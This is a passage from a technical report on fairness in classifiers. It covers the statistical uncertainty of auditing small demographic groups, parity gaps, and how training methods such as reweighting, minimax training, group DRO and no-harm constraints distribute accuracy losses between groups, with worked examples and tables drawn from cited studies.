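With enough records, fitted thresholds work well. In one of Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the smaller group made up 30% of 20,000 training records. When they aimed for exact demographic parity, the gap on 5,000 test records averaged 1.3 points, about what sampling error alone would produce.

A method for enforcing fairness can perform poorly when one group is very small, even if the dataset is large. In *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) tested a method that sets thresholds to equalise precision across groups. They varied one group's share of 25,000 training records and repeated each simulation 100 times. The method was unstable when the share was very small and improved rapidly as the share grew. They attribute this to unstable estimates of the group's probabilities, which the method uses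 to set the thresholds.

The total number of records stayed the same in that test, so the group's share and its number of records rose together. Another simulation in the paper kept the share at 30% and increased the training data from 5,000 to 25,000 records. The method improved again, and this time only the amount of data could explain it. Neither test gives a cut-off for "very small". The paper lists the shares it tested as 50% to 90%, which doesn't match its description of the results. The simulations also concern predictive parity, so they support the general point about thresholds but don't measure the error under demographic parity.

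### Measuring a change in a small group

The standard error of a group's accuracy a, measured on n of its members, is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 90% accuracy, it is 3 percentage points with 100 people and 0.7 percentage points with 2,000.

To measure the effect of a constraint, an auditor needs the standard error of a change. If the auditor scores the same people with both models, only those whose predictions switch between right and wrong matter. Let b be the number who become wrong and c the number who become right. Then

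change in accuracy = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

Suppose a test set has 2,000 people, including 100 minority members. Under the constraint, the predictions for 12 minority members change from right to wrong, those for 4 change from wrong to right, and nothing changes for the majority. Minority accuracy falls by 8 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points, and overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

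If each of the 16 people were equally likely to switch in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time (exact paired test, p = 0.077), which misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The standard error gives an approximate 95% interval from a loss of 0.3 points to a loss of 15.7, which just excludes zero. The two results differ because the interval relies on an approximation that is poor with only 16 switches. The data are compatible with a trivial loss or a very large one, so reporting "no significant change" would be misleading.

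The 1,900 majority members don't help, because none of them switched. The auditor needs more minority records. The table shows how many would give an 80% chance of finding a significant loss, assuming 16% of minority members switch in each case.

| True loss in minority accuracy | Become wrong | Become right | Minority records needed | Test set needed if the minority has a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
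| 8 points | 12% | 4% | about 200 | about 4,000 |
| 4 points | 10% | 6% | about 780 | about 16,000 |
| 2 points | 9% | 7% | about 3,100 | about 63,000 |

To measure an 8-point loss to within 2 points either way, the auditor would need about 1,500 minority records.

Published accuracies can't replace the linked predictions. A fall from 90% to 82% among 100 people could mean that 8 predictions became wrong and none became right, which would be strong evidence of a loss (p = 0.008). It could also mean that 18 became wrong and 10 became right, which would be weak evidence (p = 0.18).

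### Gaps are harder to measure than changes

A parity gap compares two groups of different people, so it has sampling error from both. An audit that reports the gap's size without its direction will also tend to overstate it, because random differences in either direction count as positive gaps. In one of Zeng and colleagues' predictive parity simulations, the best unconstrained model had no gap in precision, but the measured gap for the trained version averaged 4.6 points, even with 5,000 test records.

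Detecting gaps in true positive rates requires particularly large samples. If the rate is near 80% in two groups, detecting a 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 1,000 people with positive labels in each group, or about 6,700 patients per group if 15% have the condition. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, puts the requirement at roughly 8,000 patients per group, although its own table gives only a 73% chance of detection at that size. None of its 78 subgroups was close to that size. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black uninsured patients, had 30.

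When a group has very few positives, its measured true positive rate can take only a few values. Brzezinski and colleagues trained models on samples of 1,100 records from the Adult dataset, varying the proportion with positive labels. At 1%, each sex had only about two positives in the test data, so its true positive rate was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. The measured gap between the sexes became unstable, and the two rates were more likely to be exactly equal by chance.

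Selection rates don't have this problem, but very small groups can still be impossible to test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated the smallest group in which an auditor could find a significant disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the disadvantage to a group of 10 is significant only if the model refuses at least 9 of them. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because even 35 refusals would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

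Fixed cutoffs do not allow for this uncertainty. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, a rule that flags any gap over 10 points would have found a violation in about half of the splits. Their test, which takes group size into account, found no significant gap in any of them. It could also detect a gap under 10 points in a large group, which the fixed rule would miss.

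Even smaller differences can change results near a pass mark. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) audited models repeatedly, changing only the numerical settings of the computation. Of the 17 pass-or-fail results whose 95% interval included the 5-point pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did.

The same audit included a group's error rates only if the group had at least 100 records, 30 positives and 30 negatives. Even so, one comparison of true positive rates used only 43 hospital encounters in one group and 31 in another. If both rates were near 50%, the standard error of the gap would be about 12 percentage points. The encounters came from only 38 and 24 patients, respectively. Repeat visits by one patient provide less information than visits by different patients, so the real uncertainty was probably greater.

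### Eight evaluations of one tool

A few records can reverse the apparent effect of a constraint. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports eight evaluations of ThresholdOptimizer, an open-source tool that sets a threshold for each group after a model is trained. The evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law school, lending, healthcare and education, and some used several kinds of model.

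Narla measured demographic parity as the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates, with no minimum group size. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 people in six racial groups, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The table compares the gap across all groups with the gap across groups of at least 30 people.

| COMPAS model | All groups, before constraint | All groups, after | Groups of at least 30, before | Groups of at least 30, after |
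|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54.5 points | 71.4 points | 38.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Random forest | 56.8 points | 71.4 points | 20.2 points | 16.3 points |
| Gradient boosting | 85.7 points | 57.1 points | 36.1 points | 20.0 points |

The constraint seems to have made two of the three models worse when every group was included, but it improved all three when the eight people in the smallest groups were left out. Four of the six gaps for all groups are exact multiples of one-seventh, as we would expect if each were the difference between the selection rate of the seven Asian defendants and a rate of 0% or 100%. A group of one person always has one of those two rates. The same small groups are why the baseline gradient boosting model had an equalized odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Without them, the gap was 0.296.

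Across the study, 14 combinations of model and dataset had a demographic parity gap of more than 20 points before the constraint. The constraint reduced the gap in 9 of them when Narla counted every group, and in 13 when Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records. These totals include two versions of the same law school dataset. Keeping only one version changes the results to 6 and 10 of 11 combinations, or to 7 and 11 of 12, depending on which version is kept.

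The remaining exception was a random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. The constraint had increased this model's gap from 23.5 points to 36.3. Narla had set the thresholds on the records used to train the models, but a random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores for those people are a poor guide to its scores for new ones. With thresholds set on a held-out quarter of the training data, the gap fell to 0.7 points. A similar failure on healthcare data also reversed.

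That 0.7-point gap is uncertain because the mathematics dataset has only 395 students. Even a test set with half of them would give a standard error of about 7 points for the gap between the sexes. Holding out records also leaves fewer for training. For logistic regression and gradient boosting, the held-out thresholds reduced the gap by less than the original ones in all four comparisons.

### Parity by predicting more defaults

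Narla's consumer lending evaluation had plenty of data, but its parity gap was misleading for another reason. The models predicted default, and the groups were four income bands. Before the constraint, gradient boosting flagged borrowers in the lowest band as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model had reached it by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every band, up from less than 4%.

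Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted, so at least half of the people the constrained model flagged would have repaid. Its accuracy was at most about 80%, which a model that flagged nobody would achieve. Narla doesn't report accuracy for this evaluation, or accuracy by group for any of the eight evaluations.

We can't attribute all of those extra flags to the parity constraint. The baseline used the standard 50% cut-off, while the tool chose thresholds that maximised balanced accuracy under the constraint. With a 20% default rate, balanced accuracy gives extra weight to defaulters, so maximising it tends to flag more people even without a parity constraint. Narla, an independent researcher and the study's only author, acknowledges this change of objective but didn't run an unconstrained model that maximised balanced accuracy. The comparisons of group sizes are more informative because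 they measure the same models with and without the smallest groups.

### Keeping or dropping tiny groups

The parity gap is mostly noise if an auditor keeps groups of one and seven people, but dropping them leaves out the people who may lose the most accuracy because their groups are the smallest shares of the population. Legal exclusions for small categories create the same problem.

A minimum of 30 records removes the most extreme results but doesn't make the others precise. In a group of 30 with 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points. The smallest loss that could be significant in the exact paired test is 20 points, with six predictions becoming wrong and none becoming right.

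Another option is to keep every group but multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. As Ferrara and colleagues point out, this gives less weight to unfairness in small groups. A 40-point gap in a group with a 1% share would count the same as a 0.8-point gap in a group with a 50% share. Overall accuracy also weights groups by their share, which is why it can hide a small group's loss.

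### Getting more from few records

Pooling several years of data adds more real people to the sample. Three years with 100 minority members each would reduce the standard error in the worked example from 3.9 points to 2.3. The auditor should score everyone with the same two models, but the applicants themselves may have changed between years. Pooling different groups is riskier. Combining the Asian and Native American defendants would give a larger group, but a loss for one could cancel a gain for the other in the combined result.

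**Oversampling** helps an audit if it means recruiting people so that minority members make up a larger share of the sample than of the population. The auditor can then weight the groups by their true shares to calculate overall accuracy. Copying existing records adds no information. Ten copies of each of the 100 minority records would appear to cut the standard error from 3.9 points to 1.2, although the evidence would still come from the same 16 people. In training, copies can increase a group's influence, as reweighting does.

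**Model-based estimates** add assumptions to the data. For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method that starts by treating every possible selection rate as equally likely. If a model gave the only Native American defendant an unfavourable prediction, the 95% interval for that group's rate of favourable predictions would run from about 1% to 84%, because one person provides so little information about the rate.

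Other models are built on the assumption that groups resemble one another, and they pull a small group's estimate towards the average. This reduces noise, but it can also remove the loss that the auditor is looking for. If the auditor assumes that accuracy changes are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points across groups, the measured 8-point loss, with its standard error of 3.9, shrinks to about 1.7 points. That assumption is especially doubtful under demographic parity, where we have reason to expect larger losses in smaller groups.

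Reporting intervals keeps an auditor from treating a lack of evidence as a pass, though it doesn't add information. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), simulated audits detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing the raw gap, its interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. It also recommends calling a group "unresolved" when the data can't settle the question, and then examining how the system makes decisions.

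For a parity constraint, some of that evidence can be exact. A developer that adjusts thresholds knows how far it moved each one, even if the test set includes few minority members. If the minority's threshold moved much further than everyone else's, that would be a reason to look for more records. The developer can also count how many minority applicants get a different decision under the constraint. This count doesn't require true labels, so it can include every minority applicant the developer has scored.

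## Training methods that limit the small group's loss

A lender that finds that its model has lost accuracy on the smaller group can retrain it with a different objective. The simplest change is to give the two groups equal total weight, whatever their sizes.

### Equal weight for each group

Ordinary training weights each group's errors by its population share. If the minority's share is 10%, the lender can give both groups a weight of 50% by counting each minority record nine times as heavily as each majority record. Zeng and colleagues' threshold formula, also given in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), divides each group's correction by that group's share. Equal weights replace both shares with one half, so the two thresholds move equally far.

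In the earlier example with uncertain outcomes, a 30-point gap and a score density of 1, the minority's threshold now falls from 0.50 to 0.35 instead of 0.23, and the majority's rises to 0.65 instead of 0.53. Each group loses 0.15² = 0.0225, or 2.25 percentage points, of accuracy. The table also shows intermediate weights.

| Weight on the minority | Minority loss | Majority loss | Overall loss |
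|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (its population share) | 7.3 points | 0.09 points | 0.81 points |
| 20% | 5.8 points | 0.36 points | 0.90 points |
| 30% | 4.4 points | 0.81 points | 1.17 points |
| 50% | 2.25 points | 2.25 points | 2.25 points |

Equal weighting shifts some of the loss from the minority to the majority and makes the total larger. Among 1,000 applicants, it prevents about 5 expected mistakes in the minority and adds about 19 in the majority. The lender also makes fewer loans, because 15 minority applicants gain approval and 135 majority applicants lose it, instead of 27 gaining and 27 losing it.

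A smaller change in the weights raises the overall loss much less. If the minority's share is p and its weight is w, the overall loss rises by g²(w − p)², where g is the gap to be closed, so the increase is close to zero when w is close to p. Doubling the minority's weight to 20% cuts the minority's loss by 1.5 points and adds less than 0.1 points to the overall loss.

Weights give the lender less control when outcomes are perfectly predictable. In that case, equal weights don't determine which group bears the loss, just as with groups of equal size. A minority weight even slightly above 50% moves the whole loss to the majority.

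### Weights that also depend on the label

A popular method called reweighting, which Kamiran and Calders proposed, sounds similar but works differently. It gives each record the weight

P(S = s) × P(Y = y) / P(S = s, Y = y).

In the opening example, each of the smaller group's 20 good borrowers gets a weight of 2.35 and each of its 80 defaulters a weight of 0.66. The group's total weight is still 100, but its weighted base rate rises from 20% to 47%, while the larger group's falls from 50% to 47%. The method therefore pushes the model towards demographic parity, at a selection rate close to what the larger group would have had without it.

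In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested reweighting on simulated medical data with accurate labels. When the minority made up 20% of the population and had the higher rate of disease (13.5% against 10%), reweighting raised the minority's false negative rate by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in false negative rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the pattern held for six kinds of model.

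These figures don't show how much accuracy the minority lost. A model that flags fewer people also raises fewer false alarms, which offsets some of the missed cases. Ionescu and colleagues also note that if the records had missed some of the minority's cases, its recorded disease rate might have been the lower of the two groups' rates, and reweighting could then have partly corrected the error.

### A search over group proportions

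Lei and colleagues' corrective method lets the training process choose the weights. Its objective is to

minimise, over models, the largest value, over nearby group proportions, of (average error + λ × parity violation),

where λ sets the strength of the parity penalty. Training alternates between changing the model and changing the proportions.

1. Start with the groups' real proportions in the data.
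2. Adjust the model slightly to reduce its error and the parity penalty, weighting the groups by the current proportions.
3. Adjust the proportions in the direction that makes the objective worse, which usually means giving more weight to the group with more errors.
4. If the proportions are now too far from the real ones, move them back to the nearest allowed values. Then return to step 2.

The developer chooses how far the proportions may move. If they can't move at all, the method is ordinary training with a parity penalty.

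Lei and colleagues tested the robust method on the samples in which one group made up 20% of the records. The table shows the negative prediction rates for the unconstrained baseline, the ordinary parity penalty and the robust method.

| Dataset and model | Overall accuracy, ordinary penalty → robust method | Negative predictions, group of 20% | Negative predictions, group of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
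| COMPAS, neural network | 66.8% → 66.0% | 74.7% → 49.0% → 62.5% | 46.0% → 46.3% → 61.6% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 66.4% → 65.4% | 74.5% → 50.2% → 61.0% | 47.0% → 48.1% → 59.3% |
| Adult, neural network | 83.2% → 82.5% | 92.3% → 77.3% → 84.6% | 74.0% → 75.0% → 83.4% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 80.6% → 80.1% | 88.1% → 69.8% → 78.3% | 67.5% → 67.9% → 76.2% |

The common rate moved from the larger group's original rate to about halfway between the two groups' original rates. Equal weights would put it near there if both groups had the same density of scores. Overall accuracy fell by another 0.5 to 1.0 points. The smaller group's predictions changed less, but we can't tell how much of its accuracy the method restored without accuracy figures for each group.

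The federated test on the Adult dataset comes closer to answering that. The ordinary parity penalty had lowered accuracy at the minority client from 82.5% to 74.8%, a loss of 7.7 points. The robust method recovered 4.5 of those points, raising accuracy there to 79.3%, while accuracy at the other clients fell from 89.9% to 89.6%.

Some of the recovery probably came from looser parity, because the minority client's parity gap rose from 2.2 points to 4.1. If losses grow with the square of the gap closed, as in the formula for uncertain outcomes, looser parity alone would account for about 1.5 points of the recovery. With a second training method, the minority client's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.0%, and its parity gap rose from 1.4 points to 4.9.

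The robust version of the first method gave the minority client 79.3% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the fair model the client trained alone. The robust version of the second method fell just short, at 79.0% against 79.1%, although Lei and colleagues say that the robust versions beat the client's own model. With these versions, joining the shared model no longer lowers the client's accuracy much, but it hardly raises it.

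### Minimising the worst group's error

Minimax training drops the parity constraint and minimises the error rate of whichever group has the highest. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) sets this up as a game between two algorithms. In each round, a learner trains the model with the lowest weighted error, then a regulator raises the weights of the groups with more errors. The final predictor picks at random among the models from all the rounds. If the learner always finds the best model, the worst group's error gets within ε of the lowest possible value after ln K / (2ε²) rounds, where K is the number of groups. With two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds.

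A second version minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit, so a developer can trade some protection for accuracy.

Minimax training can leave a parity gap because selection rates don't appear in its objective. The lender's baseline has an error rate of 10% in both groups. If no model can do better in either group, minimax training can't lower the error rate, and the 24-point gap in selection rates remains.

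Minimax training doesn't always require groups to have equal error rates. On COMPAS, Diana and colleagues found a minimax model whose group error rates ranged from 29.5% to about 32.5%. A method that forced the rates to be equal was worse for every group, with error rates of 38% to 39%. The researchers measured these rates on the training data, so the rates for new defendants could differ.

Minimax training protects the group with the highest error rate, which may not be the smallest group. The income model described earlier was wrong more often about men than about women, who are the minority in the Adult dataset. Minimax training would give men more weight, and women's error rate could rise as long as it stayed below men's. With three or more groups, many models can have the same highest error rate but differ widely in the other groups' error rates. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021)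 chooses among them by minimising the second-highest error rate, then the third-highest, and so on.

Comparing raw errors can also mislead if one group is harder to predict. One alternative is to minimise the largest "regret", which is a group's error minus the lowest error any available model could achieve for that group. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show how this can fail. They predicted workers' incomes in North Dakota from age, which was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising regret captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but made predictions for white workers worse than guessing the average income. Their method gives each group the same fraction of its possible improvement, which was 57% in this example.

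That method guarantees that no group does worse than it would under a trivial prediction, such as the average. This guarantee is weak for a minority that already had an accurate model.

### How developers draw the groups

Most of the recent evidence on minimax training comes from group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a version for neural networks. Alloula, Jones and colleagues showed in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) that its success depends on how developers define the groups. For one of their four datasets, they trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They arranged the training data so that patients with a pacemaker usually had the condition, a pattern that held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, pacemakers and the condition were unrelated.

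Grouping images by pacemaker and diagnosis lets training give more weight to the images that break the misleading pattern. Grouping by sex is the obvious response to a gap between the sexes, but 80% to 95% of the weighted images still follow the pattern however a developer weights the two sexes.

The table gives averages over the four datasets for group DRO and for resampling, which balances the groups in each training batch. In the X-ray data, attribute S is sex and attribute A is whether the patient has a pacemaker.

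| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off S group | Accuracy gap between the S groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Attribute S | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Attribute A and the label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and the label | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Across all four methods in the study, grouping by S alone reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments. None of the methods used a parity constraint, so the study doesn't measure the loss that demographic parity causes. It does show that giving a group more weight may not help if its weight isn't the cause of its errors.

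Other recent results are modest. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO consistently improved average group accuracy, but usually by less than two newer methods. Robust training without group labels was even less reliable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested five tabular datasets, on which an ordinary neural network averaged 44.7 out of 100 for the worst-off group. Three robust methods scored between 43.2 and 47.8 for that group, but 2 to 3 points below the ordinary network when averaged over all groups. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, beat two of the three with a worst-group score of 46.0, without robust training.

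### Pareto efficiency and the no-harm condition

A model is Pareto-efficient if no other available model lowers one group's error without raising another's. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) explain in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* that, under mild conditions, a model that minimises a weighted sum of the groups' errors is Pareto-efficient whatever the weights. This is not guaranteed if the weights also depend on the label, as in Kamiran and Calders' method, or if the developer adds a fairness penalty. On three samples of US employment data, models trained with a penalty had higher errors than necessary. Tanji and colleagues instead search for the group weights that give the best value of a chosen fairness measure, which keeps the model efficient.

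In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) define "Pareto-efficient fairness" by comparing each group's accuracy with the best that any model could achieve for that group. They then choose the efficient model whose percentage shortfalls are most nearly equal across groups. This rules out models that serve one group as well as possible and neglect the other, which can also be efficient.

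| Model in their example | Accuracy, group a | Accuracy, group b |
|---|---|---|
| Best for group a | 83% | 55% |
| Best for group b | 63% | 77% |
| Equal accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Pareto-efficient fairness | 71% | 63% |

The last model is more accurate for both groups than the equal-accuracy model. But if the lender had been using the model that is best for group b, switching to the last model would lower that group's accuracy by 14 points.

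The no-harm condition described earlier rules out that switch, because no group's error may exceed its level under the unconstrained baseline. The condition compares a model only with that baseline, not with every alternative as Pareto efficiency does. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) includes the condition in the training problem and gives each group its own classifier. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues the same goal without using the sensitive attribute and reports no violations on any of its datasets. Those results come from the settings with the best test accuracy, so they may be optimistic.

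### When no-harm and parity conflict

Demographic parity can make the no-harm condition impossible to meet. The groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus any parity gap that remains. If no group's error may rise above its baseline level, then

parity gap ≥ difference in base rates − sum of the baseline's group error rates.

The lender's base rates differ by 30 points, and its baseline has an error rate of 10% in each group. Any model that raises neither group's error rate must therefore leave a parity gap of at least 30 − 20 = 10 points. Exact parity would add at least 10 points to the sum of the two error rates, so at least one group would lose 5 or more points of accuracy. No training method can avoid this, but a method can influence which group bears the loss.

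If the baseline were less accurate, with error rates of 20% and 15%, their sum would exceed 30 points and the inequality would allow exact parity. Parity could still cause harm, because the baseline may already be the most accurate model available for each group. When an attribute-aware model is the most accurate for each group, it is the only Pareto-efficient outcome, and any constraint that changes its accuracy makes some group worse off. Developers can then avoid harm only by improving on the baseline's predictions, for example with new features or more data.

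### What the 2026 benchmark found

Tan and colleagues tested the no-harm condition on seven image datasets, comparing 13 methods with a carefully tuned baseline. They used validation data to choose each method's settings and separate test data to check the results.

RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training images, was the only method that met the condition on all seven test sets. It helped because it made the model more accurate for both groups, though it isn't designed for fairness. Group DRO met the condition on one dataset and made predictions worse for both groups on five. GapReg, which adds a fairness penalty to the objective, met it on none and also made predictions worse for both groups on five. DFR met the condition on all seven validation sets but only two of the test sets, so a developer who checks for harm only on the data used to choose the model can easily miss it.

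With augmentation, the accuracy gap between groups grew on five of the seven datasets, although Tan and colleagues describe the method as consistently improving parity. Augmentation also did little to improve demographic parity. The table gives results for predicting wavy hair in CelebA photographs, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Higher parity scores mean more equal selection rates. MCDP is another method that penalises disparities.

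| | Baseline | RandAugment | Group DRO | GapReg | MCDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 86.6% | 86.7% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, less accurate group | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.2% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, more accurate group | 90.5% | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.1% | 84.7% |
| Demographic parity score | 67.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 75.9 | 93.1 |

The two methods that greatly improved parity made predictions less accurate for both groups. Judging from the figures, the less accurate group made up about 58% of the test images, so this comparison provides little evidence about small minorities.

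The benchmark also covers vision-language models, which answer written questions about images without training on the specific task. On the Facet dataset, where women are 24% of the people, the task is to tell whether a face is visible. Without a parity constraint, Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.9 points more accurate overall than the trained baseline, but 0.5 points less accurate for the group with lower accuracy. The published totals imply that this group was the women.

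Removing bias from such a model can also lower accuracy for both groups. SFID, a modified version of the image-text model CLIP, had a smaller accuracy gap on CelebA than CLIP did (13.7 points, down from 16.0), but it was about 1 point less accurate for one group and about 3 points less accurate for the other. Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. LLaVA-1.6's average accuracy rose as the model grew from 7 billion parameters to 34 billion, but its average gap widened from 3.9 points to 7.3. These are all older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

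### What each method needs

The choice of method often depends on whether the developer may use group labels, and when.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels at prediction | Effect on the parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights with a parity constraint | Yes | Only for separate thresholds | Can close it |
| Robust search over group proportions | Yes | No | Nearly closes it |
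| Minimax training | Yes | No | May leave it unchanged |
| Group weights chosen to improve a fairness measure | Yes | No | Narrows it as far as efficient models allow |
| Separate classifiers under a no-harm condition | Yes | Yes | Limited by the no-harm condition |
| Data augmentation | No, except to check each group's accuracy | No | Little effect in the CelebA test |

A US lender that can't consider race or sex in its decisions couldn't use separate classifiers or thresholds for those groups. The robust search and minimax training use group labels only during training. So does a method from Jung and colleagues, which applies group DRO separately to each true label to narrow gaps in true positive and false positive rates. The group weights start equal, but at strong settings the more accurate group's weight can become negative. Training then rewards mistakes in that group, which could cause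 levelling down. Changing predictions only for the unprivileged group, as Chen and colleagues tried, also doesn't spread the accuracy loss across groups.

Any method with a parity constraint can also allow part of the gap in selection rates to remain. In the example with uncertain outcomes, if the lender uses equal weights and allows a gap of 10 points, a third of the original, each group loses 1 point of accuracy instead of 2.25. Overall accuracy also falls by 1 point, only slightly more than the 0.8 points lost under exact parity with ordinary weights.
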